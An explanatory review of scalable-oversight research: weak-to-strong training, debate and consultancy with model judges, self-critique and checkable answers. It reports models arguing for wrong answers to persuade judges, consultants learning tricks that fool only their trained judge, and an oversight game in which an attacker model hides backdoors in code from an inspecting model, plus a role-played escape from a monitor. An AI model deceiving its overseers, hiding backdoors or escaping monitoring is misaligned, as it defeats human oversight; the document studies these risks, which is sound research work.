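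Charikar and colleagues also proved a version without the last two assumptions. It adds error terms that depend on how closely $V$ can approximate the truth and on the number of examples. The terms that depend on the number of examples shrink with its fourth root, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. The added terms matter in practice. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement for all eight supervisors. With the largest supervisor, the student's error was 1.07, while this simple formula gave 0.90. The formula still identified the best of the eight students, so it was more useful for choosing between supervisors than for predicting a student's error.

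The theorem does not cover the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, which used classification tasks and finetuned more than the final layer. In classification, a student can also disagree with its supervisor by giving a wrong answer where the supervisor was right. The larger student in the earlier table disagrees with its supervisor on 26% of questions but is only 14 points more accurate, because it corrects the supervisor's errors on 20% and makes new ones on 6%.

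### Regularisation and better features

The bound takes the student's features as given. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied simple models in which they could vary the features and the training separately. They found three sources of improvement, one of which does not require the student to know more than its supervisor.

That source is regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small so that it fits less of the noise in its data. If the teacher trained with too small a penalty, it absorbed noise, and a student trained with its own penalty can remove some of it. If the teacher's penalty was already optimal or too large, the student never does better than the teacher. Both are linear models with the same inputs, so the improvement doesn't come from eliciting knowledge the student already had. Some published weak-to-strong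 improvements could have the same cause, and researchers could check by tuning the supervisor more carefully. Regularisation gives no obvious reason for larger students to improve more. In the analysis, a student with more parameters than training examples can beat the teacher only if its penalty is within a limited range, and in some cases no penalty works.

Moniri and Hassani then gave the student features partly aligned with the true function, as pretraining might. With good enough alignment, the student could outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between the learned direction and the true one, so a correlation of 0.9 gives about three times the benefit of 0.5. This is the closest of the three to the elicitation explanation. This mechanism would produce a size trend if larger models have better-aligned features, which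 is plausible but is an assumption of the analysis.

Finally, the student can combine its own knowledge with the teacher's. Holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, for example, requires both logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, and vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to the language. A small teacher can learn the vocabulary from correct examples without learning to reason. A large student that already reasons well can then learn the vocabulary from the teacher's flawed labels. Moniri and Hassani proved that this works for a single training step in a small neural network, but warned that longer training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard skill.

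### What the supervisor knows and the student does not

In the language example, the student learns something new from its supervisor, which goes beyond elicitation. Goel and colleagues looked for such learning in real language models. They first measured how similar the supervisor and student were before weak-to-strong training. Their score is based on how much more the two models agree than independent models with the same accuracies would. A score of 0 means no extra agreement, and higher scores mean the models make more of the same mistakes.

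The finding that students gained more when the two models differed more rests on a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Most of this probably reflects differences in accuracy, because the correlation fell to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. The remaining correlation is statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

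Goel and colleagues then separated the two kinds of improvement. They finetuned a reference copy of each student on correct labels to estimate everything that elicitation could bring out. On test questions where the supervisor was wrong and the reference was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. Where the supervisor was right and the reference was wrong, that student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge that only the supervisor had.

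The second figure probably overstates how much knowledge passed between the models, because some of the reference's errors will be on borderline questions that the same model could have answered correctly after a different training run. The comparison still supports elicitation as the larger effect, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The same data put numbers on their argument that the usual ceiling is too low. The average accuracies were:

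| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling from combining both models' knowledge | 89.2% |

The students recovered about 46% of the performance gap with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher one. Although they were larger than their supervisors, they started out less accurate because the supervisors had already trained on the task. A student can therefore be "strong" in potential and still have something to learn about the task.

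### When students learn the errors after all

The finding that larger students copy fewer errors comes from short training runs, and copying can increase within a run. In the reward modelling task, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen every example once. The student was learning the supervisor's systematic errors, which it could do without seeing any example twice, whereas ordinary overfitting comes from memorising particular examples. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising throughout training.

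The language tasks showed the same problem. Stopping each run at its true peak, rather than at its best agreement with the weak labels, would have raised PGR by about 10 percentage points. At large gaps the shortfall was about 15 points, and the confidence loss cut it to roughly 5.

These results need not conflict with the agreement trend, because the two compare different things. A much larger student can reach a high peak accuracy, lose some of it as it starts to copy its supervisor, and still finish with fewer copied errors than a small student. In that case, the advantage of size depends on how long training continues.

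*Distillation Scaling Laws* reports the extreme case, in which larger students given enough data came to match their weaker teachers. The student's disagreement with its teacher then falls to zero, and so does the improvement that the bound guarantees. This explains only where the student ends up, not why it does better than its teacher before then.

How soon a student reaches that point depends on the supervision. In those experiments, the teacher supplied probabilities for every possible next token across billions of tokens of text. Human labels are far scarcer and each carries less information, which may keep a student from fully imitating its supervisor. This protection is weaker when the supervisor is an AI, because it can produce labels almost without limit.

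Pretraining with a small teacher shows another cost. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* compared students trained partly on a teacher's predictions with models of the same size trained only on real text. The results for the smallest teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters, became worse with student size on two of the three measures:

| Student size | Prediction of text like the training data | Prediction of other kinds of text | Accuracy on downstream tasks |
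|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | +0.1% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 3.8B | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

On the first measure, the 8-billion-parameter student lost 1.9% under the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and 0.6% under the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher. These results use the best weighting the researchers tried, which for this student gave the smaller teachers only 20% of the weight, the lowest setting above zero.

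The baseline is training on real text, which helps a larger model more, so a larger student could lose more from a poor signal without copying more errors. The comparison is closer to measuring how far a student falls short of its ceiling than how far it exceeds its teacher. The result does mean that a larger student's ability won't make up for bad supervision on every measure, even when most of the training signal is correct.

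Another problem is that supervisor and student may make the same mistakes. Better training would not fix this, because the student would have no better answer of its own and nothing to learn from the supervisor. Goel and colleagues tested 130 language models on two broad sets of multiple-choice questions, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap their accuracy would produce by chance. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of it, and the cause remains unknown.

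This comparison covers models of similar accuracy, so it does not mean that a very small supervisor and a very large student are becoming alike. It matters more when the supervisor is also a capable model, as in the later steps of bootstrapping. Shared errors would also be hard to notice, because the student and supervisor would agree on them.

### Human answers and human errors

All of this evidence comes from small models supervising students on tasks that people can already do. Burns and colleagues name two ways this could make their results too optimistic about people supervising superhuman models.

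The student may have seen good answers to the task, or close variants of them, during pretraining. This problem, called pretraining leakage, was already raised for the language tasks. No one could have written down superhuman answers, so a future model might hold such knowledge only in a form that is harder to bring out. Leakage probably affects the few-shot prompting results most, as Burns and colleagues suspect, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has seen. Leakage could even produce the size trend if larger models retain more of their pretraining data.

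The image experiment shows that leakage can't be the full explanation, because its students had learned from unlabelled images. But the stronger student recovered a smaller share of the gap, so the experiment supports elicitation, though not the claim that elicitation works better in larger models.

The other difference is that the students had not been pretrained to predict a small language model's errors. Future models will have read vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones. What a person would say could then be as salient to the student as the true answer, or more so. Burns and colleagues call this imitation saliency.

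Imitation saliency is the more serious difference for the claim about size because it could reverse the trend. Leakage would make students look better than they are, and perhaps exaggerate the trend. The elicitation explanation depends on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to represent, and human errors may become easier to represent as models grow. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made more human-like mistakes.

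Burns and colleagues propose a test in which third-grade children supervise a strong model. The children would make human errors on questions whose correct answers the researchers know. If larger students still copied fewer of those errors, the evidence for elicitation would no longer depend on the peculiar mistakes of small models.

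## Debates before model judges: accuracy as debaters improve

In a debate, unlike in weak-to-strong training, the stronger models argue before the overseer decides, so their extra ability can make the verdict more or less accurate. In experiments with language models as judges, accuracy has risen, stayed the same or fallen as debaters improved. The result depends mainly on whether an opponent argues the other side and how much the judge relies on the arguments.

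### Debater skill and accuracy on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. They kept only hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and wrote their arguments simultaneously in each, so neither could rebut the other's arguments until the next round. The researchers told the judge to trust only quotations that the checking tool had verified.

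A debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, so the judge read about the same amount under either protocol. Without such limits, a debater could raise its rating just by writing more, because the GPT-4-Turbo judge preferred longer arguments. The judge also read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, since model judges tend to favour one place in the order.

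When GPT-4-Turbo argued, choosing the best of 16 candidate arguments, the model judge picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate. The judge was right 54% of the time after a consultancy and 48% with the question alone. A judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. On 400 questions, about eight times as many as in the main comparison, debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between the unaided judge and the judge with the story.

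To test how accuracy changes with debater skill, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models, including GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Some used best-of-N selection. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a second model writes several critiques of an argument, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises its argument. Like the judge, the preference model couldn't read the story, so it selected for what would persuade a judge without access to the text.

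The debaters first played a tournament on 291 questions and were rated only by which side the judge picked. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions to measure the judge's accuracy, which had a strong positive correlation with the debaters' ratings. Choosing arguments because they won also made the judge more accurate, even though neither the selection nor the ratings used the correct answers.

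Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending the right answer and for defending the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating.

However, the debaters' range of skill was modest. Averaged over several model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. At these ratings, GPT-4-Turbo would be expected to beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in about 76% of matches. GPT-4-Turbo also stopped improving when it sampled more than 16 arguments, although the run with 32 used a higher sampling temperature, which may have hurt it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, consider the trend ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4, which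 matter most for predicting what stronger models will do.

Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model, which was a concern because GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the preference model and the best debater. Accuracy also rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. With a different preference model, GPT-4-Base, accuracy was lower and less strongly linked to debater rating. If selection had mainly found arguments that exploited the judge, a mismatched preference model should have made the verdicts more accurate. But GPT-4-Base also had a strong bias towards one answer position, so it may just have been bad at choosing arguments.

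Verified quotations probably explain part of the trend. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones relied more on invented or inexact ones. In a separate test, the judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue and most accurate when they could only quote. Adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. The rating therefore partly measures skill at finding evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without the quotation check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

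### The opposite trend in consultancy

The same methods of strengthening a model made the judge less accurate in consultancy, because consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made these models good at defending correct answers, which left them more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

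Taking a majority vote over several judgments raised accuracy by about 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting cancels errors that vary from one judgment to the next, so the judge's errors in consultancy were probably more systematic.

A judge that agrees too readily could produce much of this decline. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Michael (2024) objected that the judge in the consultancy experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In his paper with Arnesen and Rein, the figure is over 90% for the strongest consultants.

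To see how much this matters, let *a* be the share of right answers the judge accepts from the consultant and *b* the share of wrong ones. Half of the consultancies defend a right answer, so:

$$\text{consultant's win rate} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

A judge that accepts 90% of all answers can be at most 60% accurate, which happens when it accepts every right answer and 80% of the wrong ones. As the win rate approaches 100%, accuracy has to approach 50%. Accuracy for consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo was 54%, which means the judge accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

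A judge in a debate can't fail by agreeing with whatever it is told, because accepting one debater's answer means rejecting the other's. Khan and colleagues were therefore comparing debate with a protocol in which an agreeable judge was bound to do badly.

Arnesen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a less agreeable judge. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with their consultant 72% of the time even before they trained the consultant to persuade, so they finetuned the judge on human verdicts to make its confidence better match how often it was right. With the finetuned judge, training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50% but did not change the judge's accuracy.

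This result counts against the idea that more persuasive consultants always make a judge less accurate. But it is a limited test of strong consultants, because these were much smaller models and never persuaded the judge much more than half the time. Khan and colleagues saw accuracy decline with consultants that persuaded their judges far more often. A calibrated judge might resist such consultants too, but this experiment did not test that.

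### Tasks without a hidden text

A judge that can't read the story depends on the debaters for nearly everything it knows about it. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when the judge has all the information and lacks only ability. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. Five, which the researchers call closed tasks, hid nothing and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The ninth combined text with images.

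Gemini Pro 1.5 argued before four judges, one of which was Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but a more demanding comparison is with the judge answering the question directly, without any help:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
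| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no stronger than itself. With the two preferred judges, debate had a small advantage or none on closed tasks, and a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is the lowest of four, one for each judge. On the tasks with a hidden text, all the judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

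To test how accuracy changes with debater strength, Kenton and colleagues used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection. Each wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged. On tasks with a hidden text, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed little. Debaters were still more persuasive when defending the right answer, but on these tasks that advantage did not clearly grow with their rating.

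The slopes in the two studies aren't directly comparable because the rating scales differ. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91% on Khan and colleagues' scale and 86% on Kenton and colleagues' scale. No debater in Kenton and colleagues' main rating test was stronger than the judge. The results were broadly similar with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge, although Gemma 7B did relatively better.

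Kenton and colleagues suggest that debater strength matters more with a hidden text because the judge has no other source of information. Stronger debaters may also help less on the logic task because the judge ignores correct objections. In a sample of 12 failures on that task, the judge's own logical errors caused 11, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

Best-of-4 selection raised the debaters' ratings without significantly improving the judge's accuracy, and longer debates didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues consider both results mildly bad signs for debate as a training method, because best-of-N selection is supposed to approximate training. Their version approximated training less closely than Khan and colleagues' did, since the debating model chose its own best argument rather than the one the judge would prefer.

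Michael mentions another experiment with a gap in ability, by Charlie George of the research company Elicit. Arnesen and colleagues cite it as evidence that GPT-3.5 can supervise GPT-4-level debaters on knowledge questions, but Michael calls the results very preliminary.

### When the model chooses its own answer

In the experiments so far, researchers told the models which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy, where the model defends its own choice unopposed, with open debate, where a copy of the model has to argue for the other answer.

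The model chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. A judge that always agreed with the model would be equally accurate. In open consultancy, the judge came close to always agreeing, since the model was about equally persuasive whether its answer was right or wrong.

The judge rejected many more of the wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, but also more of the right ones. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy on tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the two were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and debate was less accurate with weaker judges.

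In training, a judge's ability to reject wrong answers matters more than its overall accuracy suggests. A judge that accepts nearly everything provides little new information and reinforces the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. By that standard, open debate is the better source of feedback even where its overall accuracy is lower. But its advantage would shrink if stronger models were wrong less often, because the judge would have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake.

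### Training the debaters

Choosing the best of a few arguments doesn't change the model that writes them. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early experiment in which Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic tried training both the debaters and the judge. The models were versions of Claude 2, and the questions again came from QuALITY, with the text hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's.

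Reinforcement learning rewarded a debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. At the same time, the judge learned from the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 other questions, averaged over all the debaters, accuracy rose as the judge's training continued:

| Stage of training | Judge reading both arguments | Judge seeing only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
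| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The improvement in accuracy came from a better judge rather than better debaters. A judge trained on the same questions without arguments didn't improve, so the judge that saw the debates must have become better at using them. Later versions of the debaters won more often, but when the two sides were equally skilled, the judge's accuracy wasn't strongly related to debater rating.

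Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, although the trained judge did better. A skilled model defending a wrong answer could often beat a weaker one defending the right answer. In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so rising accuracy there is little evidence of how well debate works when the honest debater is weaker.

Arnesen and colleagues later found that training only the debaters had a positive effect. They started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, finetuned it on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, and then trained it on debates against itself. At each of its two turns, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaged over the continuations.

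For the training itself, they modified direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. The standard method records only which text is better. Their version also uses how much better it is, by converting the two rewards into a target preference:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r(y_0) - r(y_1))\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a speech, $\gamma$ is a constant, set to 7 for debate, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the speeches lead to confidences of 0.70 and 0.50, the target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80% in favour of the first. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.50 give a target of about 94%. The model's own preference comes from how much more likely each speech has become since the start of this training:

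$$\text{model's preference for } y_0 = \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_0 - g_1)\big), \qquad g_i = \log\frac{\text{current probability of } y_i}{\text{starting probability of } y_i}$$

Here $g_0$ and $g_1$ measure that change for the two speeches, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from where it started. Training shifts the model's preference towards the target, and a small extra term encourages it to write the better speech.

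As with best-of-N selection, learning to win was enough to make the judge's verdicts more accurate. The debater's win rate against other versions saved during training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on this model's debates, and the debater never received the correct answers.

Debaters and consultants also learned different habits in training. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start of this stage. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this varied a lot, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech came from its first. The debaters' win rates under the trained judge correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they learned evidently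 worked only on the judge they had trained against.

However, the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and the debater was an 8-billion-parameter model. Only the debater could read the story, but the judge was much more capable. The 4-point improvement is good evidence that debate training can help a capable judge that lacks information. It doesn't show whether the same training would help a judge that has trouble following the arguments.

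### Seeing both sides or seeing a rebuttal

Debate differs from consultancy in two ways. The judge sees a case for each answer, and each debater can attack the other's case. Arnesen and colleagues separated the effects of these differences with two more versions of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores the consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees the other's case.

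| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides, scored separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with rebuttals | 77% |

These figures average over the versions saved during training. Letting the judge compare two independent cases accounts for 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate. The remaining 2 points may not come from rebuttal either, because only the debaters had trained against an opponent. In a separate test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates.

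The other experiments are consistent with this. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as debates went on. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from three turns over one. Radhakrishnan's judge did better than a judge given no arguments, even though the debaters never saw each other's arguments.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's errors. These experiments mostly support a simpler explanation, that reading the best case for each answer helps the judge, and better debaters make better cases. This benefit is still useful for oversight, but it may not extend to questions where a false answer looks well supported until someone finds the flaw. The debaters may also have been too weak to make good use of rebuttal, so rebuttal could matter more with stronger models.

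Double consultancy came close to debate in average accuracy, but it did not become more accurate as the consultants became more skilled. The opponent may therefore matter more during training than when the judge decides. Repetition and unsupported claims are easier to notice beside an opponent's evidence, so a debater has less to gain from learning to use them.

### Separate ratings for judges and debaters

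All of these studies rank debaters by how often they win. Engels and colleagues instead rated the overseer and its opponent separately and plotted those ratings against general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot replies. In debate, every model served as both judge and debater, on 20 questions from each of four datasets.

On the TruthfulQA dataset, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its own general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. QuALITY and a logic dataset gave similar results. On the fourth dataset, BoolQ, both ratings stayed mostly flat.

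The experiment therefore suggests that stronger judges help and stronger debaters do no harm. It doesn't support the idea that a wider gap between debaters and judge helps, because stronger debaters don't change the accuracy of the verdicts and a weaker judge reduces it.

The flat line that Engels and colleagues found may not contradict Khan and colleagues' rising curve, even though both studies used QuALITY, because they measured debater ability differently. Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy against skill at winning debates, whereas Engels and colleagues plotted it against general ability, and a model that people like chatting with isn't necessarily better at finding the decisive quotation. The flat line is good evidence against a large effect of debater ability, but with only 20 questions per dataset, Engels and colleagues could have missed one the size of the 4 points that Arnesen and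 colleagues measured.

In the backdoor-code game, one model hides a malicious change in a working program, and another, the overseer, inspects the code. The change must pass the program's ordinary tests, produce a wrong output on an input the attacker chooses, and escape the overseer's notice. The attacker's rating rose faster with general ability than the overseer's did, so strengthening both models by the same amount favours the attacker.

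Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those written by weaker models. The steep line mostly reflects programming ability, and it might flatten once nearly every attempt works. It could also become steeper if future models learn to hide their changes better.

The results may differ from those in debate because the extra ability goes to different sides. When both debaters are copies of one model, a stronger model argues both the honest and the dishonest case better. In the backdoor game, only the attacker improves. The other two games fall between these cases. In Mafia, a hidden-role game, both sides improved with general ability, but the players looking for the deceiver improved faster. In a role-played escape attempt, the monitor improved while the escaping AI stayed roughly level.

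Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed with a 400-point gap in general ability, allowing for intermediate overseers between the weakest and the strongest model. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for the escape game. Debate's figure was by far the highest, but it was barely better than chance, because a judge that guesses is right in half of all debates.

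| Study | What varied | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debater rating, hidden story | Accuracy rose; strong correlation |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultant persuasiveness | Accuracy fell towards 50% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Debater rating, hidden text | Small rise in accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Debater rating, closed tasks | Little change |
| Anthropic | Judge training | Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% |
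| Anthropic | Debater rating, equal opponents | No strong effect |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Debate training | Accuracy rose by 4 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Consultancy training | No trend |
| Engels and colleagues | Judge's general ability | Judge's rating rose on three of four datasets |
| Engels and colleagues | Debaters' general ability | Roughly none |
| Engels and colleagues | Both sides' general ability, backdoor code | Attacker gained faster than inspector |

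## How stronger models could make the truth easier to judge

In self-play, a stronger model makes the judge more accurate only if the honest side gains more from the extra ability than the dishonest side. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave a reason to expect the honest side to gain more. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not prove this claim, and wrote that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

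### The honest side's advantage in rating points

Khan and colleagues' separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers make it possible to put numbers on this claim. Let $R_c$ be a debater's rating when it defends the correct answer and $R_i$ its rating when it defends the incorrect one. If the ratings predict results well, the judge's accuracy in self-play is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R_c)/400}}$$

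The judge is right 50% of the time when the correct side has no advantage, 64% when it has a 100-point advantage, 76% at 200 points, 91% at 400 and 99% at about 800.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so total skill doesn't affect the result. The table compares a hypothetical weak model with three stronger ones.

| | Rating for correct answers | Rating for incorrect answers | Advantage | Judge accuracy |
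|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 100 | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Stronger, both sides gain equally | 400 | 300 | 100 | 64% |
| Stronger, correct side gains more | 400 | 200 | 200 | 76% |
| Stronger, incorrect side gains more | 300 | 300 | 0 | 50% |

All three stronger models would usually beat the weak one, but only one of them would make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues' debaters behaved like that one. On Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks, the correct side's advantage did not clearly grow as debaters grew stronger.

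The formula also hides differences between questions. Suppose the correct side has a 400-point advantage on four fifths of the questions and a 400-point disadvantage on the rest. The judge would decide about 75% of the questions correctly, almost the same as with a 200-point advantage on every question. But if developers trained a model on those verdicts, it would learn to give false answers on the fifth where the correct side is at a disadvantage.

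### Why skill might help the honest side more

A lie has to fit everything else the judge can find out. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see the photograph. Each player can reveal one pixel. For example, the honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would continue above or below that spot, so the liar has to explain the surrounding area too. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully. As both players become more skilled, the liar invents better explanations, but the opponent also finds more flaws in them.

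A mathematical example shows how an opponent can help a weak judge find an error. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives the counts again. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can then reject the wrong total after some subtraction and one simple test, which takes far less time than counting the primes.

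Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They consider a judge limited to checks whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When a single model presents an answer, this judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked that quickly. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly.

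The result helps explain why accuracy might rise with the debaters' ability. Bob wins the argument about primes only if he knows which half Alice got wrong, and a weak Bob would have to guess. More capable debaters come closer to the perfect play the theorem assumes. However, Irving and colleagues also assume the two sides are about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute.

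The only full experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels of its strokes. With six such pixels chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player defended the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. Both players could see the whole image and searched thousands of possible continuations before each move. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% when the players chose them.

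The honest player won less often when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. An honest debater loses much of their advantage when the rules prevent them from showing the evidence against a lie.

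Both players in this experiment were close to optimal, and Irving and colleagues didn't compare them with weaker ones. The experiment is evidence that the truth can have an advantage when both players are strong, but not that this advantage grows as players improve.

### Better critics and subtler flaws

A model that finds more flaws in other answers probably also leaves fewer obvious flaws in its own. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured both effects at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They finetuned five language models of increasing ability on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The same model did both jobs, so the critic was always as capable as the writer. Human labellers judged whether each critique was valid and helpful.

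Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The labellers found nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. Even among summaries in which the labellers had found a flaw, those by larger models were harder for a model to criticise helpfully.

But the larger models improved even more as critics, so in terms of the rating formula, the side exposing errors gained more from scale than the side making them. When each model criticised its own summaries, the share of helpful critiques rose with the model's ability, even though the flaws in the stronger models' summaries were subtler.

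This trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, which included addition and logic puzzles. Saunders and colleagues write that they have no strong reason to consider it fundamental, and they don't know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to critique. All their models learned by imitating people, so none had been rewarded for hiding flaws from a critic.

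In one test, some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was meant to be hard to detect, and others looked for problems in them. With critiques from the best model, labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries considered about the same share of the critiques valid in both cases (71% and 73%), so the labellers looking for flaws weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

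A critic helps the judge only with the flaws it mentions. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed in larger models, which suggests that the models still recognised flaws they did not mention. The judge may therefore not benefit from all of a stronger model's ability, and it can't use a critique it doesn't understand, even one that names the flaw.

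### Training a model to be checkable

Stronger models could also help the judge by writing answers that are easier to check. They don't need an opponent to do this, but greater ability alone doesn't seem to make their answers more legible. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

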